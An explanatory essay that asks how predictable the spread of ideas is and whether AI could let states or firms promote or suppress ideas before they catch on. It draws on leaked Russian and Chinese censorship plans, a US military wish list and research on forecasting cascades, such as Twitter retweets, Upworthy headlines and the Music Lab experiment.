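# How predictable is the spread of ideas, and could AI be used to control it in advance?

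## What preemptive influence means and why AI is thought to make it possible

Preemptive influence is acting on an idea before it is widely known, in order to promote it, block it or shape how people receive it. The practice is old. A press office does this when it circulates a rebuttal a week before a damaging book comes out. The newer fear is that artificial intelligence (AI) will let governments, companies and political campaigns do this routinely, by identifying which ideas are about to catch on early enough to promote or suppress them.

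A Russian project is a concrete example of this fear. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, announced that they had broken into the network of the General Radio Frequency Center, an arm of Russia's main internet censor, Roskomnadzor. *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), an investigation by the Russian news outlet IStories, which had access to more than two million of the stolen files, reports that the center was planning a system named Vepr ("boar"). Vepr was to scan the media and social networks for "points of information tension", meaning publications whose spread could provoke a public reaction. It would then forecast how each one would spread and whether it might become an "information threat", and pass the results to the security agencies. The Bell's *A regulator leak helps us understand how censorship works*, a second account of the leak, adds that the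 planners wanted Vepr to predict protests, publish automatic denials and block content.

In Vepr's technical documents, the planners justified acting early by pointing to the Soviet Union of the mid-1980s, where in their view "sleeping" points of tension grew rapidly once somebody activated and promoted them. They wanted preventive work to focus mainly on whoever distributes a message, and much less on its readers. The center's staff were already compiling reports, partly by hand, on many of the 101 topics in the files, including President Putin's health, criticism of Russian schools and "cowardice of modern Cossacks".

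It is unclear how much of this ever worked. The center expected Vepr to be running by the end of 2024, but one of its managers warned in an email that sanctions made deadlines hard to predict and that the war had taken up the available specialists. The center's existing software did poorly at the much easier task of recognising banned text that was already online. An internal presentation put the neural network's accuracy in January 2022 at 79% for child pornography and 14% for material about Islamic State. A companion system was supposed to predict how far a given item would spread, but IStories found no sign that anyone had built that function. According to Ukrainian intelligence, cited in *Kremlin intensifies digital repression* by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Vepr and a sister system are in use and blocked 1.289 million online resources in 2025. However, Ukraine is at war with Russia,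 and blocking existing pages requires no forecast. Leaked plans can also fail. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) reported that a contractor for another Russian agency, the FSB, failed to deliver a working AI media-monitoring assistant.

This ambition predates today's AI. Global Voices' *Russia Launches ‘Predictive System’ for Monitoring Protest Activity Online* (2015) described an earlier Russian attempt and compared it with EMBERS, a US-funded system for forecasting events. The political scientist Jay Ulfelder thought such systems could anticipate protest "with some accuracy", especially shortly before the event.

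### What sets it apart

In preemptive influence, an actor targets an idea because of what the actor expects it to become. That reason distinguishes preemptive influence from ordinary persuasion, censorship and advertising, which overlap with it and can use the same tools.

Someone who writes an editorial against a popular tax doesn't need to predict its popularity, since the tax is already popular. A censor who deletes a post after a million people have read it is also reacting to something that has already spread, too late to stop those people from reading it. An advertiser starts with a product to sell and pays for people to see the message, usually openly, without considering whether a rival idea would have caught on without the advertisement. Advertising becomes preemptive when, for example, a company that expects a scandal buys up the relevant search terms before newspapers print the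 story.

The definition applies whatever the motive, so a health agency that warns people about a false vaccine rumour before they encounter it is also exercising preemptive influence. The definition concerns ideas, whereas much of the writing on predictive policing and surveillance concerns people. In practice the two overlap, as they did in the plans for Vepr.

Preemptive influence is hard to study because when an actor suppresses an idea early, nobody sees how far it would have spread if left alone. The actor can count every idea that failed after its intervention as a success, though most ideas fail anyway. Only a comparison with similar ideas that nobody tried to influence can show whether the intervention made a difference.

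### Cascades and the reproduction number

In research on how ideas spread, a *cascade* is the chain of shares that follows when one person passes on an item and others pass it on in turn. Its *reach*, or cascade size, is the number of people or shares it ends up including. If a woman posts a photograph, three friends share it and one of those friends prompts two more shares, the cascade has a reach of six, counting the original post.

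*Persistence* is how long an idea stays in circulation or in people's beliefs. It is distinct from reach, since a joke may reach ten million people and be forgotten within days, while a belief about a minority may circulate among a few thousand people for decades.

A *narrative* is a claim or story that many separate posts repeat in different words. One example is "sending conscripts to the front", a topic on the Russian list. A soldier's mother, a newspaper and an anonymous account can each express it without using that phrase. A narrative can therefore grow large through thousands of small cascades, without any single post going viral. A censor whose program follows one link or searches for one keyword will miss most of it.

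The *reproduction number*, written R, is the average number of new shares that each share produces. The term comes from the study of epidemics, where it stands for the average number of people whom one infected person infects. It leads to a simple formula for the average size of a cascade. Count the first post as 1. On average it produces R shares. Each of those produces R more, which makes R × R, or R², in the next round, then R³, and so on. When R is below 1 each round is smaller than the one before, and the total settles at a finite sum:

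1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average cascade has about 1.4 posts (1/0.7) when R = 0.3, 10 when R = 0.9, and 20 when R = 0.95.

Raising R from 0.9 to 0.95, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the average reach, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.35 increases the reach only from 1.43 to 1.54. An actor who can change R slightly when it is already close to 1 therefore gets a large effect for a small effort. But near 1, small errors in estimating R also cause large errors in forecasting reach. An analyst who knows only that R lies between 0.90 and 0.96 has to allow for an average reach anywhere from 10 to 25.

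The formula holds for a simplified model with R below 1. The model assumes that R is the same for every share, regardless of who shares the item or when, and that there are always more people who have not seen it. If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, but real cascades of that kind stop when they run out of interested people.

It also gives only an average, which a few big cascades can dominate. If R is 0.9 and shares arrive independently and at random, the number of shares each post gets follows a Poisson distribution. About 41% of posts then get no shares, and more than half of all cascades consist of one or two posts, although the mean size is ten posts.

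### The threat in four premises

The fear that AI will make preemptive influence possible on a large scale rests on four claims.

1. Foresight: the actor can tell early which ideas would spread and last.
2. Leverage: an early act changes the outcome in the direction the actor intends.
3. Scale: AI makes this cheap for many ideas at once, without exposure or backlash.
4. Durability: the effect lasts.

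This four-part argument is a reconstruction, as most people who have published versions of the worry stress one or two of the claims and leave the others implicit. Separating the claims helps because the evidence for each comes from different research, and the conclusion needs all four. Without foresight, an actor has to guess where to spend its effort, and without leverage it cannot act on what it foresees. If the method works but draws attention, exposure may give the idea more publicity than it would otherwise have had. An effect that fades in a week would matter in the last days of an election but hardly at all to a government worried about the next ten years.

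The first premise is a matter of degree. Researchers often grade forecasts by explained variance, the fraction of the differences in outcome that a forecast accounts for, and a forecast that is far from perfect may still be useful. How accurate it must be depends on the other premises. An actor can tolerate many false alarms if acting early takes almost no resources and nobody notices, but only a few if each act risks a scandal.

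### Who has stated the worry, and how firmly

The most explicit description of preemptive influence comes from a weak source. In *Mechanized Propaganda*, an essay on US military doctrine that first appeared on LinkedIn, Brad N. (2026) predicts a shift from spotting enemy propaganda to "pre-viral interdiction", and from rebutting it to "upstream narrative inoculation". Together these describe foresight and leverage. But the essay proposes a doctrine and does not test a system, so it shows little more than that people in the field think in these terms. Brad N. also warns that tools built against foreign propaganda run on the same platforms that citizens use, and can drift into "narrative control" at home unless explicit rules separate the two uses.

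Better evidence comes from China, where officials have been buying something like early-warning systems for years. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces the market to a 2016 directive that made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", the Communist Party's term for surges of online anger. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, hospitals, courts and tax offices began to pay private firms for systems meant to flag criticism before it grows into such an incident. One of the firms, GoLaxy, was already selling a monitoring product in 2009, and its example of what a client might want to catch was the previous year's scandal over contaminated milk powder.

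Ohlberg cautions that most systems for posting comments still depend on human operators, that the fully autonomous ones seem to be mainly in testing, and that the firms' impact "should be neither exaggerated nor underestimated". Early-warning systems also flag criticism that is already trending, which is much easier than picking out a complaint that nobody has yet repeated.

*How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (Ong, 2026) argues that surveillance is becoming "more precise and preemptive", with contractors letting some online discussion continue, stopping the rest, and heading off "online mass incidents" before they reach the streets. The underlying research, *Outsourcing Surveillance* (Ong, Nie and Lee, 2026), draws on more than 3,000 public procurement documents and interviews with a dozen people with a stake in the trade. Procurement records are good evidence of what agencies paid for,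 but much weaker evidence that a warning came in time or that the incident would otherwise have happened.

The idea of acting early can also be applied to people. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Vanderbilt University researchers Benson and Goldstein (2026) analysed leaked files from Geedge Networks, which makes censorship equipment. The company's research teams were exploring whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could combine location histories, browsing and social ties into profiles of "harmful" individuals and predict what they would do next. Benson and Goldstein warn that such systems could flag people for suppression "before dissent emerges". They add that the systems' current abilities are unclear, that their accuracy may disappoint their designers, and that a shortage of advanced chips seems to have slowed the work. But they argue that even inaccurate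 predictions would be dangerous, because they would lead the state to target harmless people and would frighten everyone else. That argument holds for repression but applies less well to controlling ideas, since suppressing the wrong idea does nothing to stop the one the state is worried about.

The pair were less cautious a year earlier, in an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), which called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated" and no longer hypothetical, with GoLaxy as the example. Ohlberg, writing later about the same company, cites researchers who judged that the fake accounts in its files were at an early stage and not yet running sophisticated campaigns. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue more broadly in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI is not a silver bullet for dictators and that the technology has inherent weaknesses.

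Other writers base the worry on AI itself. Matt Freear's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, cites research suggesting that a chatbot can predict a user's intentions after a few exchanges. It warns of automated mass manipulation but concedes that the technology is "far from perfect". However, the ability to predict what one person wants does not establish an ability to predict what a million people will pass to each other. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the third premise, describing fleets of AI-run accounts that adapt as they go. It presents the harms as conditional and the eventual impact as "not predetermined".

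The broadest version of preemptive influence appears in writing on AI and political power. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the possibility that people's ability to understand events and act in their own interests "might be eroded". One scenario in an 80,000 Hours interview with the researcher Rose Hadshar has a few oligarchs shaping the information environment and, through it, people's ideological commitments. The oligarchs would need channel control, the power to decide what people see, but they would not need to forecast the spread of particular ideas. Platforms, some governments and the makers of AI assistants have this power to varying degrees.

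### The weaker version

The argument can work without its first premise, that an actor can predict which ideas will spread. An actor who watches everything and responds within minutes could instead notice an idea as it starts to spread and act before most of its eventual audience has seen it. This still counts as preemptive influence, because the idea is not yet widely known. The premises about leverage, scale and durability are unchanged.

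Speed is easier to achieve than foresight, but relying on it makes the argument depend more on the third premise. In the simple model above, with R at 0.9, more than half of all cascades end after one or two posts. An actor that intervenes at the first sign of any idea spreading will therefore spend most of its effort on ideas that were about to die out, and each intervention adds to the risk of getting caught. Waiting for clearer signs of growth would waste less effort, but by then more people would have seen the idea.

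Much of what governments have asked for, including the Chinese early-warning systems, fits this version better than the full one. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports another example, a wish list from US Special Operations Command, which runs many of the American military's influence campaigns abroad. Its planners complained that the information environment "moves too fast" for soldiers to keep up with. Over the next five to seven years, they hoped to buy AI agents that would scrape online discussion, answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and influence audiences "in real time". They also wanted "comprehensive models of entire societies" on which to test campaigns before launching them. Those models would forecast how people react to the military's own messages, but not what people will come up with themselves.

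A spokesman for the command told The Intercept that humans would oversee such systems and that its operations do not target the American public. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, doubted that the systems would achieve much. Russia had already automated some of its influence work, and he judged the program "not very good". He also recalled a network of fake accounts run by US Central Command, which researchers exposed in 2022. The network had failed to gain traction on Twitter or Facebook, and its exposure embarrassed the Pentagon.

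## Forecasting an idea's reach before it is released

A *forecast before release* uses only information available before an item starts to spread, such as its words and pictures, its topic, the time of posting and the poster's record. An actor needs this kind of forecast to promote or block an idea before anyone has seen it. A *forecast from early spread*, which researchers often call peeking, also uses the first shares. Peeking is usually more accurate, and it suits the weaker version of the argument, in which the actor watches everything and reacts quickly.

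Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) note in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* that a film's opening-weekend takings predict its total revenue well. A studio can use them to adjust its marketing, but they come too late to help anyone make a successful film. Similarly, a censor who wants to stop a pamphlet before it is released cannot use its first week of sales to predict its reach.

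### Explained variance

*Explained variance*, written R², has nothing to do with the reproduction number R. It compares a forecast with the crudest alternative, which is to guess the average for every item. For each method, the researcher takes the gap between the guess and the actual result for every item, squares it and adds up the squares. Then

R² = 1 − (total for the forecast) / (total for always guessing the average)

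Suppose a small account publishes two posts, which get 0 and 2 shares, and a large account publishes two more, which get 2 and 12. The average is 4. Guessing 4 every time misses by 4, 2, 2 and 8, and the squared errors add up to 88. A forecaster who knows each account's average predicts 1 share for each of the small account's posts and 7 for each of the large account's. These guesses miss by 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the squared errors add up to 52. R², the fraction of the variation in shares that the forecast accounts for, is 1 − 52/88, or about 0.41.

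A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and guessing the average has an R² of 0. On new data, R² is negative when a model does worse than guessing the average. Cabezas Palacios (2026), in *The Single-File Test*, got an R² of −0.38 predicting the first day's views of 17 posts on X from technical features and the soundtrack of each video. Seventeen posts are too few to support any wider conclusion.

Because the formula squares the misses, the most widely shared posts dominate the result. In the example, the post with 12 shares contributes 64 of the 88. Some researchers therefore use the logarithm of a cascade's size, which gives the largest cascades less weight. Their figures are not directly comparable with those based on raw counts.

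### Who posts matters more than what they post

Martin and colleagues tested how well retweets on Twitter, now X, could be forecast before a tweet was posted. They collected tweets from February 2015 that contained links, discarded likely spam, and kept only links to 100 popular English-language sites. This left 852 million tweets from about 51 million users. They counted retweets until the end of March. Fewer than 3% of the tweets were retweeted by ten or more users.

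The researchers trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last. Splitting the data by time matters because a real forecaster can learn only from the past. The researchers also gave the model different groups of facts in turn to find out which helped.

| What the model knew | R² in the test week |
|---|---|
| The link: its website, subject, topic and time of posting, and how well the same link had done before | below 0.05 |
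| Basic facts about the poster, such as number of followers and age of the account | about 0.2 |
| The same facts, plus the average number of retweets the poster had received in the past | 0.42 |
| Everything together | about the same |

On a smaller set of 183 million tweets, for which the researchers had every feature, the best figure rose to 0.48. The poster's past success alone did almost as well as all the features combined. Measuring how closely a tweet matched its poster's usual subject added almost nothing, although the researchers had expected closer matches to do better.

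A forecast with an R² of 0.4 is useful, but it mostly captures differences between accounts. It can show that a celebrity's next post will probably travel further than a plumber's, which follower counts already suggest. It is little help in predicting which of the celebrity's next ten posts will take off, and even less in predicting which idea will. Such a forecast would have been more useful to the Russian planners of Vepr, who wanted to concentrate on whoever distributes a message, than to someone trying to pick out ideas.

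Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variance comes from chance rather than weak models, and they support this with simulations covered in a later section. The Twitter data alone cannot settle the question, because the model's information about each link's content was limited to crude labels, such as its website, a subject category and one of 100 topics that software had assigned from the page title. It did not include the article's text. The near-zero score for content therefore shows that those labels carried little predictive information. A model given the full text might have predicted better, and recent work with language models tests this.

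### Right on average, wrong on single cases

*Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011), an earlier study of Twitter, had found the same pattern. It followed 74 million cascades that 1.6 million users started in the autumn of 2009. The median cascade was the original post alone, and the average was 1.14 posts. The researchers used each user's first month to predict the average size of that user's cascades in the second month. Only two of the facts they tried proved useful, the user's number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before.

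The forecast had an R² of 0.34. But when the researchers grouped users by predicted influence, each group's predicted average closely matched its actual average, with an R² of 0.98.

Both figures can be true at once. In the four-post example, the forecast of 7 shares for the large account matched the average of its two posts, which got 2 and 12, but missed each by 5. Statisticians call such a forecast well calibrated. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days to which it gives a 30% chance of rain, even if it cannot tell in advance which days those will be. On Twitter, big cascades tended to come from users with many followers and a good record, but they were so rare that most such users did not produce one.

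Bakshy and colleagues advise marketers to pay many people to spread a message and rely on the average result, as investors do with a portfolio. A calibrated forecast is enough for that strategy. It is much less useful to a government that needs to know whether one particular idea it fears will spread.

Bakshy and colleagues also tested whether human judgement of the content would improve their forecasts. They drew 1,000 links from cascades of all sizes, including the 100 largest, and paid online workers to rate how interesting each page was, how positive it made them feel and whether they would share it. Removing spam, dead links and pages in other languages left 795 links. Those that people found interesting or uplifting spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the model did not improve its forecasts for single posts, which had an R² of 0.31.

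The paper's explanation is that people usually explain success by looking only at successes. Someone who examines ten viral videos will notice that they are all funny, but will not see the thousands of equally funny videos that nobody shared. The test used far fewer posts than the main analysis, and it forecast the reach of single posts, which varies more than a user's average. It is therefore good evidence that interesting content is not enough to make a post spread, though only weak evidence that content is irrelevant.

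### Same author, same link, different words

If the poster's fame outweighs everything else, one way to measure the effect of the message is to compare different messages from the same poster. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, noticed that Twitter users often post the same link twice in different words. CNN's security reporters, for instance, posted two tweets promoting the same story about Paula Broadwell, the woman at the centre of the Petraeus scandal. The tweet about her wish to return to normal life got 5 retweets, and the one about new photographs and her fight against her portrayal in the media got 29.

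Tan and colleagues started with 1.77 million pairs of tweets, where each pair was two versions of a message by the same author. They kept only pairs posted within 12 hours of each other by authors with more than 5,000 followers, threw out the half with the most similar wording, and then selected the pairs with the widest gaps in retweets, which left 11,404. The task was to say which version got more retweets, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

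When 106 people guessed which of two versions of a message had been shared more, they were right 61.3% of the time on average on a sample of 100 pairs. The study's classifier, which used word counts and features such as length and resemblance to newspaper headlines, was right 66.5% of the time, and 65.6% of the time on 1,770 new pairs from authors who were not in its training data. The versions that were shared more tended to be longer and more informative, and to contain more emotional words and explicit requests to share.

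The researchers trained a second classifier on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in their collection. It also used the author's follower count and the time of posting. The classifier distinguished popular from unpopular tweets 98.8% of the time when author and topic varied freely, but was right only about 55% of the time on the controlled pairs. A system can therefore score almost perfectly at predicting popularity while capturing very little of what makes a message work. For a product marketed as able to spot viral content, it matters which of these two tests it has passed.

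Even the controlled test was generous, since it left out the pairs in which the two versions did about equally well.

### Asking a language model and training one

Large language models process text far better than the software of 2014 did, so they might detect things in a message that earlier systems missed. Several teams have tested this on data from Upworthy, an American website known for its emotional headlines. As Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024) explain in *LOLA*, its editors wrote several headlines for each article and showed them to visitors at random with equal probability. The site recorded how many people saw each headline and how many clicked. Differences in clicks therefore reflect the headline, not the time of day or the fame of whoever shared it.

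In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used these data to compare a model that was asked which of two headlines readers would click with one that was first trained further on the actual clicks. They trained on experiments from before October 2014 and tested on 2,892 pairs from the following months, up to April 2015.

Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, correctly predicted which of two headlines got more clicks 53.7% of the time when simply asked, barely better than chance. Training it on click data raised its accuracy to 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far larger commercial model, reached 72.1% without such training, slightly less than a simple statistical classifier trained on the same data. Showing another commercial model, Sonnet 5.5, the ten most similar headline pairs with their results did not help much (71.2%). A model about a thirteenth the size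 of Qwen3-8B reached 83.2% after training on the click data.

One test pair was two headlines for an article about Batman and post-traumatic stress. "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" drew clicks from 1.20% of viewers, while one ending in "What gives?" drew 0.27%. Both untrained models picked the less popular headline, and the trained model picked the more popular one. The small untrained model generally favoured headlines with question marks, although in the real data a question mark tended to reduce clicks.

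These are the strongest results so far for forecasting a message's success before release, and they show that the crude labels of 2016 missed a good deal of the information in a message. But the task was narrow. The pairs come from the two thirds of experiments that had a clear difference between two headlines, and each pair is the clearest in its experiment. When the trained models had to pick the best of all an article's headlines, about four on average, they succeeded 46 to 47% of the time. Success meant a click by someone the site had already shown the headline, so no chain of sharing could amplify a lucky start. Every headline came from one publisher, whose audience the models had learned.

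The test headlines date from a later period than the click records used for training, but the underlying model was first trained on text that may include them. Upworthy published only its winning headlines, so a model that had memorised them could pick out the winners without predicting them. To test for this, Jung and An gave the model the first half of each of 600 headlines. It completed 0.17% of them exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, although Jung and An did not check whether the model had memorised any click counts.

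Elaborate prompting does not close the gap. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked two commercial models to rate Upworthy headlines, either as a generic reader or as a panel of ten invented people of different ages and backgrounds. The models picked the best headline 55% and 62% of the time as the generic reader, but only 39% and 42% as the panel. Maiorano used 188 experiments selected for having a clear winner, with no separate later test period.

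Training also helps with some other kinds of content. On 200 new short videos, Jung and An's trained model judged which had more likes relative to their views with 78% accuracy, against 58% for a commercial model that they only prompted. Both models had the videos' titles and the text from their frames. In a larger sample of 942 videos, a forecast based only on video length was right 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the commercial model. Neither approach predicted how long people watched a video much better than chance. Jung and An also cite PersuasionBench, an earlier test of whether models could tell which of two tweets from the same brand had earned more likes. GPT-4o was right on 60 to 62% of pairs after seeing ten examples, and a smaller model trained on like counts was right on 76 to 81%.

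The best forecasts depend on records of how a particular audience behaved, which publishers and platforms have in abundance and an outsider with a chatbot subscription does not. These forecasts also help an actor choose which version of its own message to publish, such as which of two headlines to put on an article. Predicting which article a rival will write next, or whether the public will care about its subject, is a different task.

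### Posts, hashtags and memes

Forecasts for whole posts, where topic and poster vary, are harder to compare because researchers define success differently. Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) showed this in *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, using the same February 2015 tweets. They kept one simple model, which predicted a cascade's size from the poster's past average, and changed only how they scored it. The model left 60% of the variance unexplained when scored by R² on all the tweets, but a researcher who scored it by AUC, another common measure, on a filtered subset could have called it "extremely accurate".

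AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hit gets a higher score than a randomly chosen flop, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. It can be high even when most predicted hits turn out to be flops, because flops vastly outnumber hits and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false predictions.

*Predicting Post Virality with Temporal Cross-Attention over Trend Signals* (Somvanshi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 788,873 posts published in ten Reddit communities between 2021 and 2023. A post counted as viral if it was in the top 10% of its community and had a score of at least 100. The model's inputs were the post's text, processed by a language model, its community, its time of posting and which Wikipedia articles had suddenly gained readers in the previous week. It had an AUC of 0.836, against 0.828 for a version without the year of posting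 or the Wikipedia data, and most of that small gain came from including the year.

On a looser setting, the model could flag 19,044 of 118,331 test posts as likely to go viral. It would catch 53% of the posts that did, but about two-thirds of the flagged posts would not go viral. On a stricter setting, it flagged only 434 posts and was right about 71% of them, but it missed 97% of the viral posts. The looser setting may be good enough for a moderator who wants a list of posts to review, but someone who intervened against every flagged post would waste most of their effort.

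Somvanshi and colleagues also split their data at random rather than by date, because they wanted to know whether a post matched the public mood of its own time. The model could therefore learn from posts published after the ones it was tested on, including posts about the same news event. Its accuracy might well be lower on posts published after all of its training data.

In *Forecasting the Buzz*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered 7,532 hashtags that had trended on Weibo, China's equivalent of X, between September and November 2024. They trained on the earliest 80% and tested on the rest, forecasting each hashtag's total views. They scored the forecasts partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the hashtags in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the real one.

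When three language models forecast a hashtag's views directly, after a few examples, their forecasts had rank correlations with the actual views of between 0.02 and 0.08, which is close to useless. The best conventional statistical model reached 0.33. Xu and colleagues raised this to 0.39 by having a language model write a short explanation of each hashtag's likely appeal, covering its topic, audience and timing, and feeding that text to the statistical model. The typical error in the number of views shrank by less than 2% and was still nearly a factor of three, so a hashtag forecast to get 10 million views could easily get 4 million or 28 million.

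This was also an easier problem than the one a censor faces. Every hashtag in the collection had already trended, so the model only had to rank them by size, not pick them out from the many that went unnoticed.

In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit* (2025), a language model that reads images as well as text turns each meme into a set of labels that people can check, and a separate system makes the prediction. That system also uses data from the meme's first period of spread, so its accuracy does not show how well a meme's reach could be predicted before release. *Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were still limited forecasters on Bluesky and Reddit, even with such early signals.

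## The part of success that is chance

A forecast of an idea's reach can fail for two reasons. The forecaster may have too little data or a poor model, in which case better ones will help. Or the process itself may be partly random, so that the same idea, released by the same person to the same audience, could spread widely on one occasion and hardly at all on another. Martin and colleagues compare the first case to predicting when a comet will return and the second to predicting the roll of a die, where even a perfect forecaster can only give each face one chance in six.

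*Inherent unpredictability* is the variation in outcome that remains when everything knowable about an idea, its source and its audience is held fixed. It limits how well anyone can predict the spread of an idea, and AI cannot remove that limit. The models that Jung and An trained on headline clicks did better than earlier software because they used information in the text that the earlier software had missed. Once a forecaster has used everything knowable, only chance is left, and a more capable model would not predict any better.

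### The best possible forecast

Martin and colleagues write the share of chance as

F = E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

S is an item's success, for example its number of shares. Q is everything relevant that a forecaster could know in advance, such as the item's appeal and who posts it. Var(S) is the variance of success over all items, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean. Var(S|Q) is the variance among items with the same Q, and E is the average over all values of Q. F is therefore the fraction of the variance that remains when the forecaster knows Q. The R² in this formula is that of an ideal forecaster who predicts the correct average success for every value of Q, so no real forecast can have a higher one.

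In a simple example, two ideas are equally common. Idea A ends at either 0 or 20 shares, idea B ends at either 10 or 50, and each result is equally likely. Nothing observable beforehand reveals which result will occur, so the best forecast is 10 shares for A and 30 for B. The forecast for A always misses by 10 and the forecast for B by 20, which gives variances of 100 and 400. The average variance within ideas is therefore 250. The overall mean is 20, and the four possible results (0, 20, 10 and 50) lie 20, 0, 10 and 30 away from it. The squares of those distances are 400, 0, 100 and 900, and their average, the total variance, is 350. F is the average variance within ideas divided by the total variance, which is 250/350, or about 0.71, so the best possible R² is about 0.29.

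Even that forecast has some use, because if one A and one B are released together, B ends up larger than A in three of the four possible combinations.

The limit also depends on which ideas are in the collection. Suppose idea B ended at 110 or 150 shares instead. Chance would still move its result by 20 shares either way, but the total variance would rise to 3,850 and the best possible R² to about 0.94. R² can therefore be high for a collection that mixes posts by celebrities and ordinary users, even if chance greatly affects how far each post spreads.

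In practice, nobody can measure F from ordinary data, because history runs only once. When a post gets 50 shares, an analyst cannot see how many it would have got on another run. The best R² that Martin and colleagues reached on Twitter was 0.48. The unexplained 52% of the variance combines chance with whatever their model missed. Researchers have separated the two by rerunning the same history several times with different people, by simulating it, and by comparing copies of the same photo, which the next section covers.

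### Eight histories of the same songs

In a *multiple-worlds experiment*, separate groups start from the same conditions so that researchers can compare the outcomes. The best-known example is the Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). Visitors to its website could listen to 48 songs, rate them and download them for free. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a site popular with American teenagers. The bands were so obscure that a college radio DJ and a music editor, who looked through the list before the experiment, recognised none of them.

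The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine worlds. A fifth of the visitors went to an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others went to one of eight social worlds with about 700 people each, where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measured its quality, meaning how much this audience liked it without knowing what others had chosen.

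Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, and the social worlds also showed download counts. In the second run, the social signal was stronger because the songs appeared in a single column, which the social worlds sorted from most to least downloaded.

In both runs, all eight social worlds were more unequal than the independent one. Popular songs took a larger share of the downloads and unpopular songs a smaller one, and the gap was wider with the stronger signal. To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of social worlds. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another would differ by four points. Some difference would arise even without social influence, since no two groups of 700 people have exactly the same taste, so the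 researchers also split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and compared those. The social worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the differences were larger when the signal was stronger.

The mechanism is *cumulative advantage*, in which early popularity attracts further popularity. A few early visitors happen to download a song, which raises its download count. Later visitors notice the count and try the song, and some of them download it, which raises the count again. In another world, the first few visitors happen to choose a different song. Salganik and colleagues report in their supplement that half of the participants listened to at most one song. Whatever drew a visitor's first click therefore had a large effect.

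Quality still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When success was measured by rank, songs of medium quality were the hardest to predict.

As social influence grew, people within a world appeared to agree more strongly about which songs were good, while the most popular songs differed more from one world to another. An analyst trying to learn from past successes who saw only one world would find a clear winner and could easily think of reasons for its success. Salganik and colleagues suspect that this is why experts in music, books and film fail to pick hits. The experts may know people's tastes well, but success in the market is not simply the sum of those tastes.

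The comparison between the weak and the strong signal is less secure than the comparisons within each run, because the researchers did not assign people to the two runs at random. Women and girls made up 36% of the participants in the first run and 74% in the second, after a change in recruitment. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this affected the findings much. A later experiment that used AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals instead of songs also produced an unpredictable, winner-take-all market.

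### Whether the best songs catch up

The most serious challenge to the Music Lab's conclusion comes from the same data. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each social world into an earlier and a later half and measured how well each half matched the quality ranking from the independent world. The later half matched better in all eight worlds of the first run and in seven of the eight in the second. The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means that the songs rank in the same order by popularity and quality.

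| Social signal | Earlier downloads | Later downloads | Sample of the same size without social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (random grid) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Strong (sorted list) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The last column shows how closely the later downloads would match the quality ranking without social influence. Even then the match would be imperfect, because the group is so small. When the experiment ended, the later downloads had almost reached this benchmark with the weak signal but were still some way below it with the strong one.

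Van de Rijt explains why an early lead tends to fade. Suppose that only 15% of people would choose option A over option B without knowing what others chose, but that by chance 95% of the first group picked A. If the next group gives equal weight to its own taste and to what others did, 55% of it will pick A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, A's total share drops to 75%, so 45% of the third group will pick A. A's lead keeps shrinking until B overtakes it. The lead can last only if people choose A at least as often as A's current share, which takes very strong herding.

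To observe the full correction, van de Rijt recruited 5,068 online workers and gave them seven choices between two options, including wallpapers, unknown pieces of music and film stars as candidates for president. The less popular option in each pair started with a false lead of about 93%, and it lost that lead in all seven.

The result changed when participants saw the options in proportion to how many people had already chosen them. Many never saw the unpopular option, and in two of the seven choices participants settled on the one that most people liked less. Van de Rijt concludes that when success is hard to predict, the usual reason is that people never come across the alternatives, and that a taste for following the crowd explains much less. On a social network, whoever runs the feed largely decides what people come across.

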